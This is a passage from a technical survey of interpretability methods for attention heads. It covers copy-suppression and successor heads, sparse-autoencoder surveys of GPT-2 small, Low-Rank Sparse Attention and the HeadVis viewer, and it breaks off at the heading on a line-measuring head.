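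A first-token mask is still necessary with the learned bias. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b has first-token sinks despite this bias, particularly in its middle layers. It proposes that because the learned sink has no value vector, a head must attend to a real token to write a constant vector. The sinks also strengthen and weaken from layer to layer. Every other layer in gpt-oss limits attention to a window of 128 tokens, so most tokens in a long text can't attend to the first one in those layers.

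## Copy-suppression and successor heads: choosing examples by effect on the prediction

A head can write a long vector and still barely change the prediction, so researchers can also rank examples by how much the head changes the prediction. Two 2023 studies chose examples from ordinary text this way. One explained a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words, and the other heads that continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday".

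### Two measures of effect

The cheaper measure is the head's direct contribution to a token's logit. The head's output *y_i* stays in the residual stream until the end of the model. There the model normalises the stream and takes its dot product with a vector *u_t* for each possible next token *t*. If the normalisation divides by *s_i*, the head directly adds

$$c_{i,t} = \frac{y_i \cdot u_t}{s_i}$$

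to the logit of *t*. A single run of the model supplies these numbers for every head.

The other measure is the change in loss under ablation. The loss at a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the change is

$$\Delta L_i = \log p_i - \log p_i^{\text{ablated}}$$

A positive value means that the head helped. The result depends on what replaces the head's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that replacing the output with zero gave noisy results, so it used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output. If every text used for the average contains a repeated name, the average still carries the information that a name is repeated, so the study averaged over sentences with three different names.

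Researchers also choose which paths to ablate. To measure the total effect, they replace the head's output where the head writes it and recompute all later layers. To measure the direct effect, they replace it only after the last layer, so the later layers still receive the original output.

Ranking examples by how much a head reduces the loss can give a different order from ranking them by its contribution to the next token's logit. A head can reduce the loss just by lowering the logit of a wrong token, which leaves more probability for the others. Ranking by contribution to the next token's logit would miss a head that works only in this way.

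### The head that suppresses copying

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10) are the two negative name movers from the task with John and Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* found them by replacing each head's direct contribution with its contribution from a sentence with other names. For these two heads, the replacement increased the model's preference for the correct name. The paper speculated that they help the model "hedge", since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss.

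McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They describe its main behaviour in three steps:

1. **Copying.** Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. **Attention.** The head's query at "and" reflects that prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
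3. **Suppression.** The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including "war", more likely.

The same steps explain the sentences with names. Earlier heads copy "Mary" and L10H7 suppresses the copy, which hurts the prediction in these sentences only because "Mary" is the correct answer.

To find examples, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head's effect on the output and sampled from the 5% of tokens where it had reduced the loss most. Those tokens accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

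- The model's ten most likely next tokens, read from the residual stream just before the head, included a word from the text.
- That word was one of the two tokens the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three criteria. In one, the text says Adobe users "picked easy-to-guess" passwords, but the model was about to predict "Adobe" again instead of "passwords".

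### Contexts that a ranking by weight would miss

Suppose that without the head, the model gives a wrong token the probability *p*, and that the head lowers this token's logit by *d*. The loss then falls by

$$-\log\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-d})\right)$$

The table applies this to three places in a text, using invented numbers. At each place, the key token is a wrong prediction for the next word.

| Key token | Attention weight | Its probability without the head | Drop in its logit | Reduction in loss |
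|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.008 |
| "love" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.49 |

Ranking by weight puts "love" last, although the head reduces the loss about a hundred times as much there as at "the". Ranking by the value-weighted norm could move "the" down the list if the head writes little from it. But it couldn't show that "Paris" and "love" differ in importance, because that difference comes from what the model was already predicting.

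The real head shows signs of the same mismatch. In the contexts where L10H7 helped most, its two most-attended tokens, excluding the start marker, received an average weight of only 0.21. A list ranked by weight would probably put many of these contexts far from the top, though McDougall and colleagues did not compare rankings by weight and by effect. They found that the head often fails to suppress function words such as "of" and "the", so heavy attention to one of those words would be a poor guide to the head's effect.

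This may also settle the doubt about L11H10, the noun-phrase head that Vig and Belinkov found by attention weight. It attended from "Germany" back to "prospects". McDougall and colleagues report that this head also suppresses copying, so it may have been preventing a second "prospects" instead of helping to choose a verb. Only an ablation on that sentence could confirm this.

Ranking by reduced loss is also biased, because it leaves out examples where the head raises the loss. If "love" does come next in the example, the head raises the loss by 1.01 instead of lowering it by 0.49. It lowers the average loss only if "love" comes next less than 33% of the time in such contexts, even though the earlier layers give it a 50% probability. Copy suppression therefore helps where those layers are overconfident, and McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence while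 most other heads increase it. They also found almost as many tokens where the head was harmful as where it was useful, which the top 5% of examples would not show.

### Keeping only copy suppression

A list of good examples can't show how much of the head's work the description covers. McDougall and colleagues tested this with an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each query token, it makes two changes:

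- It keeps the contributions only from the 5% of key tokens that the model most strongly predicts as the next token, and replaces the rest with their averages.
- It reduces each contribution it keeps to the part that lowers the logit of the key token itself.

They then compared the model's predictions with and without the change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if the two are identical. If π is the model's normal prediction and π′ its prediction after an ablation, the divergence is

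$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}$$

The share of the head's effect that the description recovers is

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

where each $\bar D$ is an average over OpenWebText. If the restricted head changes predictions as little as the intact one does, the share is 100%.

| Test | Share recovered |
|---|---|
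| KL divergence, both changes | 76.9% |
| KL divergence, only the change to which tokens contribute | 95.2% |
| KL divergence, only the change to what the head writes | 81.1% |
| KL divergence, the 1% of cases where the head has most effect | 88.1% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |

The headline figure of about 77% is therefore correct for KL divergence, but it doesn't mean that copy suppression explains 77% of the places where the head is active. Both averages give more weight to places where the head changes the prediction a lot, and the description fits those places best. The 45% figure is low for a related reason. If the head changes the logit of a very unlikely token that then appears in the text, the loss changes but the KL divergence hardly does. The ablation drops many such cases because it keeps only tokens the model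 already predicts.

L10H7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but the same ablations recovered more than half of the effect for many other heads in layers 9 to 11. So a score of 50% is weak evidence of copy suppression, and L10H7's score looks less striking when compared with those of the other heads instead of zero.

The head's weights provide separate evidence. McDougall and colleagues passed each vocabulary token's vector, taken after the first layer of neurons, through the head's OV circuit. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, the figure was 78.2% for token pairs with a weight above 0.1. When the token itself wasn't the most suppressed, a closely related token often was, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The result for the QK circuit was even clearer. With a token's output vector *u_t* as the query, the best-matching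 key was the same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

Explaining when L10H7 attends has so far been harder than explaining what it writes. The ablation above uses the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test whether the model's predictions are enough to produce them. McDougall and colleagues therefore recalculated the weights from the predictions alone, leaving the OV circuit unchanged. This recovered only 25% of the effect, or 61% when they included related word forms and fitted a correction for each token.

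### Later tests of copy suppression

One later dispute concerned whether L10H7 specifically suppresses false statements. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeat the sentence without its last word. Making L10H7 and L11H10 attend more strongly to the false answer made GPT-2 give the correct one more often, as an earlier study had reported. But these heads also suppressed the correct answer when the prompt stated it, which supports the broader description by McDougall and colleagues over the idea that the heads detect falsehoods. The heads' effect also varied between subject areas, so a general rule about repeated words does not fully describe it.

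It is less clear whether other models contain the same mechanism. McDougall and colleagues found signs of it in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia, a family of open models. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy-suppressing heads in small models that sort lists. In these models, the suppressing head is in the same layer as the copying head, so it can't be reacting to a copy that the other head has already made. Its behavior resembles L10H7's suppression step, but without the step that triggers it. Removing the suppressing head raised the loss slightly but didn't change the accuracy.

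McDougall and colleagues suggested several reasons why such heads might form. One is that other heads learn to copy too much early in training, and the suppressing heads then correct this. They proposed looking at saved versions of a model from different points in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for the task with two names. Early in training, Pythia models ranked the repeated name above the correct one, and the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 32% of the time. Removing the contribution of a set of copying heads reduced the error. At that stage, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gave it less than 1% of its attention. Putting this head's final parameters into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought.

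The order fits the proposed explanation, but the Pythia head differs from L10H7. It makes the repeated name, "John", less likely, which helps the model give the right answer, whereas L10H7 makes "Mary" less likely in the same task. The result makes the explanation more plausible for suppression heads in general but doesn't show how L10H7 developed.

### Successor heads

The examples for L10H7 led to a description, which the weights then supported. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) started with the weights instead, then examined ordinary text to see what else the successor head did.

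Gould and colleagues collected tokens with a natural order, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters, and ran each through a head's OV circuit. A head succeeds on "Monday" if it raises the logit for "Tuesday" more than that for any other day. A successor head succeeds on more than half of all the tokens. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, though not in every model they tested. GPT-2 Large had none. In Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12 scored eight times as high as the next best head.

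To see what this head does in practice, they took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text. At each token, they mean-ablated the head's direct effect and kept two overlapping groups of cases. In "winning" cases, no other head contributed as much to the logit of the correct next token. In "loss-reducing" cases, ablating the head raised the loss. They sorted the cases by four rules:

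- **Succession:** the next token is the successor of one of the five tokens the head attends to most, as when "15" follows "14- and".
- **Acronym:** the next token is an acronym whose last letter matches the first letter of the most attended token. For example, "MR" follows "Medical Research Council Technology (".
- **Copying:** the next token has occurred before and is among the five most attended.
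- **Greater-than:** the next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most attended, but isn't its successor.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, the other three behaviours made up a third, and 28.7% fitted none of the four rules. Gould and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other kinds of ablation. In the table, "resampled" means that they replaced the head's output with its output on random texts instead of its average output, and the last column shows the share that fitted none of the rules.

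| Effect and ablation | Succession | Acronym | Greater-than | Copying | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, resampled | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| Indirect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% | 70% |
| Indirect, resampled | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% | 73% |
| Total, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% | 46% |
| Total, resampled | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% | 46% |

These are shares of saved loss, not of the number of cases, so a behaviour that occurs often but saves little each time will have a small share. The rules also classify the text, not the vector the head writes. With five key tokens to choose from, some cases will match by chance, especially for copying. An ablation that kept only these four behaviours, like the one for L10H7, would show how much of the head's output they describe.

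The choice of group also matters, because looking only at winning cases would have hidden this head's copying. Copying accounted for 11% of saved loss in the direct test, but almost none of the winning cases were copying. Other heads probably copy more strongly, so this head helps with copying but rarely contributes most.

Gould and colleagues call the head polysemantic because completing an acronym is quite different from counting. Greater-than is easier to explain as a side effect of succession, because the head's OV circuit favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones. Attending to "first" can therefore raise the score for "third" as well as "second". They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and found directions that represent a number's last digit. Tokens such as "2", "32" and "February" share one of these directions,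 which explains how one head can handle several sequences. However, the directions didn't work well for days or letters, and they don't explain the bias towards later items.

In the examples where the head matters, the text often continues a sequence, but these examples don't show whether the model needs the head whenever it continues one. Gould and colleagues checked this on 64 prompts from numbered lists, and the head made the largest direct contribution in every one.

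The only later test of successor heads found in a search for this topic was *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which looked for them in three models with about a billion active parameters each. It used short sequences that the models completed correctly 76% to 81% of the time, and it chose candidates by their attention. In two models from the OLMo family, the best candidates at the last item gave at least 78% of their attention to that item, as expected for a head that turns it into its successor. In Pythia 1B, the best candidate gave 91% to the token before it. The models differ in their attention, but this doesn't refute the original description, because Gould and colleagues defined successor heads by their output, and a search by attention can pick a head that doesn't make the successor any more likely.

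### What ranking by effect costs

Direct effects take little computation, but total effects need a new run of the model for each ablation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that testing every head separately takes as many evaluations as there are heads. For GPT-2 small, that means 144 extra runs for each text. If each run ablates a head at every token, the loss at token 500 also reflects the head's missing output at the 499 tokens before it. Isolating the effect at a single query token therefore takes a separate run for each head at each token.

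Counting only the direct path avoids the extra runs but misses heads that work through other heads. For example, the heads that steer later heads away from "John" affect the answer mostly by changing those later heads' queries, so ranking by direct effect would leave out many of their most important contexts. McDougall and colleagues found that almost every head in layers 0 to 8 of GPT-2 small has a small direct effect. This was less of a problem for L10H7, because most of its effect on the loss was direct. The table above shows that the successor head's indirect path has a different mixture of behaviours, most of them unexplained.

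Total effects include these paths, but other heads may compensate for the ablation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, removing all three heads that copy "Mary" to the output reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%. Several backup heads began to copy the name. L10H7 and L11H10 also suppressed it less, because the removed heads no longer predicted it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to these two heads. The two also compensate for each other. If L10H7 doesn't suppress a word, the word remains more strongly predicted, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

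The 2022 study suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have led the model to compensate for missing heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models from several families also compensate for the loss of single heads on general text. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the lost head.

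That variation matters more for choosing examples than the average size of the compensation. If other heads always replaced half of the missing effect, every score would halve and the order would stay the same. Because they replace different amounts in different texts, a context where the head contributes a great deal can rank far lower by total effect. Overcorrection can even make a helpful head look harmful. Compensation doesn't change the direct effect, since the later layers still receive the head's original output. A large gap between the two scores therefore marks a context worth reading in full.

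## All 144 heads of GPT-2 small: how many jobs one head does

L10H7 mainly suppresses copying, while the successor head in Pythia-1.4B also copies words and completes acronyms. Researchers chose both heads when they already looked interesting, so these two cases don't show whether heads more often have one job or several. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. They split each attention layer's output into features, which are directions that each stand for a recognisable property of the text. They then read examples for the ten features most closely tied to each head, instead of ranking texts by the head's overall activity.

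### From a layer's output to a head's features

Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that Gould and colleagues had used to study the successor head, for each layer. Its input *z* contains every head's weighted sum of values, before the output matrix transforms it. Each of the twelve heads supplies 64 numbers, so *z* has 768. The SAE approximates it as

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot z + c_i)$$

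Here *d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, and *f_i* is the feature's activation at that token. The vector *w_i* detects the feature, and *b* and *c_i* are learned constants. For most layers, the SAE learns 24,576 features, but training penalises feature activity, so on average only 3 to 21 are active at a token.

Since *z* keeps the heads in separate blocks, each direction *d_i* also divides into twelve slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how much that head writes of the feature. Head *k*'s share of feature *i* is

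$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 in two heads and zero in the other ten, the two heads' shares are 0.57 and 0.43. If all twelve heads write a feature equally, each has a share of 0.083. For each head, the researchers examined the ten features in which that head's share was highest.

A feature has a single activation at each token, so ranking texts by it is as simple as for a neuron. The researchers looked at the 20 strongest examples, random examples from lower activation ranges, and the next tokens that the feature promotes. They calculated how much each key token adds to *w_i · z*, with the attention weights held fixed. This measures only the part of a contribution that affects one feature, and it keeps the sign, unlike the value-weighted norm, which does neither.

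A layer 9 feature, written largely by a successor head, shows how these displays work together. At "to" in "suspects, aged 16 to 43", the feature is active, gets most of its activation from "16", and promotes "17". The correct next token is "43", so the example shows what the head writes even when it doesn't help the prediction.

### What the heads do

Features became more abstract towards the middle layers. In layers 0 to 3, most features responded to single words or word pairs. Heads in layers 4 to 9 had more features for concepts such as reasoning phrases or relationships in time, and features in the last layer were mostly about grammar. The table gives some of the individual results.

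| Head | Reading of its ten features |
|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 5 | Nine respond to duplicate tokens |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Eight respond to duplicate tokens |
| Layer 4, head 11 | All ten concern the previous token |
| Layer 8, head 1 | All ten copy prepositions such as "with" and "from" |
| Layer 10, head 10 | All ten complete capital letters, with some tracking of context |
| Layer 7, head 5 | Mostly unrelated, with a group about family relationships |
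| Layer 10, head 2 | Include copying digits and completing web addresses |

Several of these readings match earlier work. Head 11 in layer 4 is the previous-token head from Vig and Belinkov's averages, and head 10 in layer 10 is their acronym head. The person labelling the features mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had already studied, so the agreement is reasonable evidence that the method finds real behaviour.

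Kissane and colleagues also tested head 2 in layer 10 without using an SAE. They wrote artificial texts for each of its two tasks and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing head 2 raised the loss most on both tasks. The results were messier when they looked for other heads' behaviours in ordinary web text, partly because their first descriptions of those behaviours were too broad, such as "succession" instead of "succession for integers".

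### The estimate of 90%

The estimate comes from counting heads whose ten features all seemed related. There were 14, or 9.7%, which leaves 130 heads, or 90.3%. An appendix divides them further:

| Reading of the ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% figure therefore includes heads with a single exception, such as head 5 in layer 0, where nine of the ten features respond to duplicates. If heads with one or two exceptions count as having one job, the share with several jobs falls to 84.7%.

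The count also depends on how broadly the annotator defines a single job. All ten features of head 10 in layer 5 track the subject of a text and promote related words. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, though Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could be considered a general "context" head. Yet head 0 in layer 9 was among the single-job candidates, with features about what is happening to time, where focus should be and what people do with their eyes. A stricter or looser annotator could easily have classified either head differently.

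Kissane and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. They reason that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second job, whereas ten related features are only weak evidence that it has just one. The first claim holds only if every feature is meaningful and belongs to the head. But in random samples of 30 features per layer, they could interpret only 60% to 97%, depending on the layer. If each head's ten features were interpretable at its layer's rate, independently of each other, all ten would be interpretable for only about a quarter of heads. So some heads may have been left out of the single-job group because of an uninterpretable feature, not a second job. This calculation can't correct the estimate, because the features most closely tied to a head may be easier or harder to interpret than random ones.

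Most heads in GPT-2 small appear to do more than one thing, but the exact figure is less reliable.

### What separate lists reveal

Giving each feature its own list prevents examples of one job from displacing examples of another, which no single ranking of a head's examples could do. For the invented head described earlier, ranking by attention weight showed only B, and ranking by value-weighted norm showed only A. If the SAE learns separate features for A and B, each gets its own 20 examples, however strong the other is.

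The same applies to the rare behaviour C, which sampling in bands almost always missed. An SAE can separate A and C if the head writes them in different directions, because it doesn't depend on one being stronger than the other.

The method can find behaviours this rare, though an SAE won't necessarily learn all of them. C occurs at one token in 20,000, and the researchers excluded only features that were active less than once in 100,000 inputs. Neuronpedia lists a layer 10 feature that is active at 0.015% of tokens, close to B's 0.01%.

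Separate lists also make it easier to check whether strong examples are typical. Kissane and colleagues checked this in a two-layer model for a feature that predicts "board" by induction. They wrote a rule that marks a token if an earlier copy of it was followed by "board". Strong activations nearly always fitted the rule, but many weak ones didn't. When they removed the feature, 82% of the total increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. So the strongest examples describe most of what this feature contributes to predictions, but they don't cover every place where it is active.

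### What ten features still hide

A common behaviour can still hide others if the SAE splits it among many features. In the two-layer model, one induction head had a share of at least 0.6 in each of 586 features. Of these, 450 passed a test for predicting a particular token by induction, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little to do with the head. Any ten of the head's features would probably describe the same job, and a second job with slightly smaller shares would go unnoticed.

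The survey doesn't measure how much of a head's output the ten features cover, whereas the ablation of L10H7 measured this for copy suppression. Some heads that matter in the task with John and Mary had no features that matched their known roles, perhaps because those roles are a small part of what they do.

Features shared between heads make it even harder to assign a job to one head. All twelve heads contribute to the layer 10 feature on Neuronpedia, and the largest share, from head 2, is only 0.15. Even for the top feature of head 9 in layer 7, that head's share is 0.49, so other heads account for slightly more than half. An unrelated feature in a head's top ten may therefore come mostly from other heads, which makes it weaker evidence that the head has a second job.

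In the two-layer model, for instance, one feature is active in questions beginning with "Which" and promotes a question mark. It depends substantially on three heads, which together carry information from "Which" to later words. The survey looked for features that rely mostly on one head, so it would tend to miss features like this that depend on several.

The shares also only approximate what heads write, because they use the slices from before the output matrix, which may stretch one head's slice and shrink another's. The researchers found that shares usually ranked features similarly to an activation-based measure, the fraction of a feature's variation that each head explains. The rankings differed more for a few heads, such as head 5 in layer 8, and the researchers recommended that measure to anyone repeating the survey.

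### Two induction heads with the same stripe

L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but their features suggested that they differ in how long a match they need. In the strongest examples for L5H1's features, at least two consecutive tokens matched the earlier passage, while one matching token was often enough for L5H5.

A repeated block of random tokens shows this poorly. In the earlier example, "red fox runs home red fox runs home", only the second "red" has a one-token match. From the second "fox" onwards, at least two tokens match, so both heads' attention patterns would show almost the same stripe.

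Kissane and colleagues tested the difference by varying the length of the match in artificial texts. They measured each head's average attention to the token that induction would predict. L5H1's average attention rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches. L5H5's was already about 0.7 with one matching token.

They then took real passages with a longer match and replaced a token so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. The same difference appeared in a random sample of training text, so it isn't limited to the heads' strongest examples. Wherever either head gave a token other than the start marker an attention weight above 0.3, L5H1 was mostly responding to longer matches and L5H5 to single ones.

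Features also helped explain what layer 5 contributes to the task with John and Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found that some heads pass on information about the position of the repeated name, but had not found how they represent it. Three important features in layer 5 were active on repeated words that had earlier stood before or after "and". To test whether position relative to "and" mattered, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from sentences that had other names and extra text. As long as the name kept its place relative to "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the correct answer, relative to a baseline with those outputs set to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

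### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

If several heads can share a job and one head can do several jobs, a whole head may be the wrong unit to explain. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this possibility attention superposition. They train a replacement for each attention layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, with many more heads. For the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the replacement has about 6,000 heads per layer instead of 12, but only the 64 most active contribute at each token.

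Each unit writes along one fixed direction. Its activation at query token *i* is a single number,

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

where *v_j* is the unit's value at key token *j*, also a single number. Researchers can rank texts by *a_i*, and the terms of the sum show which key tokens were responsible. An SAE feature also has a single activation, but its inputs come from several heads with different attention patterns. A unit has only one pattern to explain.

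He and colleagues recovered cleaner versions of known behaviours, including induction, succession and copy suppression. One unit performs induction only for "you" and draws almost equally on two of the original heads. They compared the units' interpretability with that of SAE features, using descriptions written by a language model. The units scored significantly higher in six of 24 comparisons across layers and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. By this measure, the units are about as easy to interpret as SAE features.

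The paper is less clear about how often a unit spans several original heads. The main text gives about 25%, but the appendix reports that about half of the units need more than one head to account for 90% of their output. The 25% may refer to units that need exactly two. The paper also describes the GPT-2 survey as failing to interpret more than 90% of heads, but the survey found that about 90% of heads have several roles.

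The units aren't fully independent either. In the Pythia model, each group of 64 shares one QK circuit, because giving the units smaller circuits of their own made the replacement much less accurate. Most units are inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting values, and reports far fewer inactive parameters when training starts from directions that the original heads use.

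The method is now also part of a public tool. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* includes the units in diagrams of how Qwen3-1.7B reaches a prediction and lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to a unit's attention.

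## HeadVis: two heads that strongest examples helped to explain

Low-Rank Sparse Attention replaces heads that do several jobs with smaller units, while HeadVis keeps the original heads and gives the researcher several ways to look at each one. Luger and colleagues argue that researchers need it because a head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They used it to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. For two of these heads, one that matches rhymes and one that measures lines, reading the strongest examples led fairly directly to a description, and further checks supported most of each description.

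### What the viewer shows

HeadVis opens with a scatter plot in which each dot is a head. The user chooses what the axes and colours represent, such as the head's layer, the entropy of its attention or how much it attends to the previous token. Heads with extreme scores often do something recognisable, so the plot helps the user decide which heads to examine first.

Selecting a head opens its example texts, sorted by largest attention weight into the ten bands described earlier. HeadVis shows each example as ordinary text with one colour per token, so the reader doesn't have to scan a grid with a cell for every pair of tokens. The colour shows the largest weight a token gives to any token, and a keyboard shortcut switches it to the largest weight the token receives. Hovering over a token shows where it attends. HeadVis excludes the first token when it calculates the colours, so a token that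 attends only to a sink there stays pale.

Other displays summarise many texts at once. One lists the query and key tokens with the highest average attention, and another shows how far apart the head's query and key tokens usually are. A third plots the head's internal vectors for the token pairs with the highest output norm, which for a single pair is the value-weighted norm. HeadVis ranks texts by attention weight instead.

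Finally, HeadVis can explain a single token pair in terms of features. QK attribution splits the attention score into interactions between features at the query token and features at the key token. OV attribution does the same for the head's output, pairing features at the key token with features in that output. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the features come from a ten-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once.

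Anthropic released the web interface and a specification for the two programs behind it: one that processes the corpus in advance, and a server that answers requests from the viewer. Both programs are outlines with missing functions, which Luger and colleagues suggest asking Claude to write for the user's own model. The interface also works without the server, from saved files. Attributions require a trained dictionary of features, which many models lack.

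The release leaves out some features Anthropic used internally, including a way to rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The paper says the release also leaves out the option to enter new text, but the repository specifies a server function for this, which users would have to write themselves. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code or accept contributions. Its online demos cover every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and selected heads from Claude Haiku 3.5.

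### The induction score

Luger and colleagues found their first head with the induction score, which measures how strongly a head attends where an induction head should. Let *P* be the set of token pairs in the corpus that fit the induction pattern, such as the second "Harry" as the query token and the first "Potter" as the key token. The score of head *h* is its average attention weight on those pairs:

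$$S_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \alpha^{h}_{i,j}$$

The more common version of the score uses repeated random tokens, as in the TransformerLens notebook. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also gives a rule for which heads count as induction heads. Any head scoring above 0.3 counts, and heads between 0.1 and 0.3 count only if they come before the point where the sorted scores level off.

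HeadVis uses ordinary text instead, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these. In a short random sequence repeated once, nearly every token in the second half has exactly one earlier copy, while in ordinary text a word like "the" may have twenty. The attention weights on the tokens after those twenty copies can't add up to more than 1, so they average at most 0.05. If the score counts every earlier copy, even an excellent induction head will have a modest score.

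Other studies define the induction score differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses attention to the earlier copy of the current token. At the second "Harry", a head would score high for attending to the first "Harry", whereas its HeadVis score would be high if it attended to "Potter". When the paper's score was switched to attention to the token that should come next, 86.9% of heads kept the same classification.

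A high score also doesn't show how often a head performs induction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that head 0 in layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B has an induction score of 0.94, the highest of the model's 208 heads. The paper describes the same head as "at rest" on generic text, where the head ranks 203rd on a measure taken at individual tokens. The HeadVis score has the same limitation, even though it uses ordinary text, because it averages only over places where a token has an earlier copy.

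### Matching "gleam" with "dream"

Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers tend to accept looser matches. The induction score counts only exact matches between tokens, so a researcher who uses it to find a head may not learn that the head also accepts looser matches.

One such head had a passage of verse among its strongest examples. Some of its attention there was ordinary induction. For instance, the second half of "I'm" attended to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". But the brightest word in the passage, "gleam", attended strongly to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared earlier in the text, so it couldn't have been attending to the token after a previous copy of itself.

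The example ruled out literal copying but left several other explanations. "Gleam" and "dream" rhyme, share their last three letters and both come at the end of a line. The head might have responded to any of these, or just attended to recent line breaks. To narrow the options, Luger and colleagues ran attributions for the pair formed by the second token of "gleam" and the line break. The table compares the strongest interactions with those expected in literal induction.

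| | Literal induction | "Gleam" and "dream" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at the query token | The current token is X | An "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Feature at the key token | The token after X | A line break after an "ee" sound |
| What the head writes | Predict the key token | Predict a line break |

The head matches by sound, whereas a literal induction head matches by token. Once the head attends to the line break, it copies it in the usual way, which makes another line break more likely after "gleam". The looser matching is therefore entirely in the QK circuit.

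Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Some match items by position, such as the first item of one list with the first item of another.

The evidence that the head matches "gleam" and "dream" by sound comes from attribution, not from changing the text. A simple further test would be to replace "gleam" with a word such as "glow". If the sound matters, attention to the line break should fall. The first token of "gleam" also attends to the break, before the word is complete, and the attribution for the second token doesn't explain why. An attribution for one pair of tokens also doesn't explain why this line break received more attention than others in the passage, because the attention weight depends on the scores of all the other key tokens too.

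Attribution also depends on accurate descriptions of the features. Researchers usually describe a feature by reading its strongest examples, so they face the problem of interpreting examples again, this time for features instead of heads. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to end a line. They found dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, but couldn't tell them apart from examples until they tested the features on artificial texts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which looks for the same mechanism in open models, similarly reports that automatic descriptions often miss what features do in counting.

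### A head that measures lines

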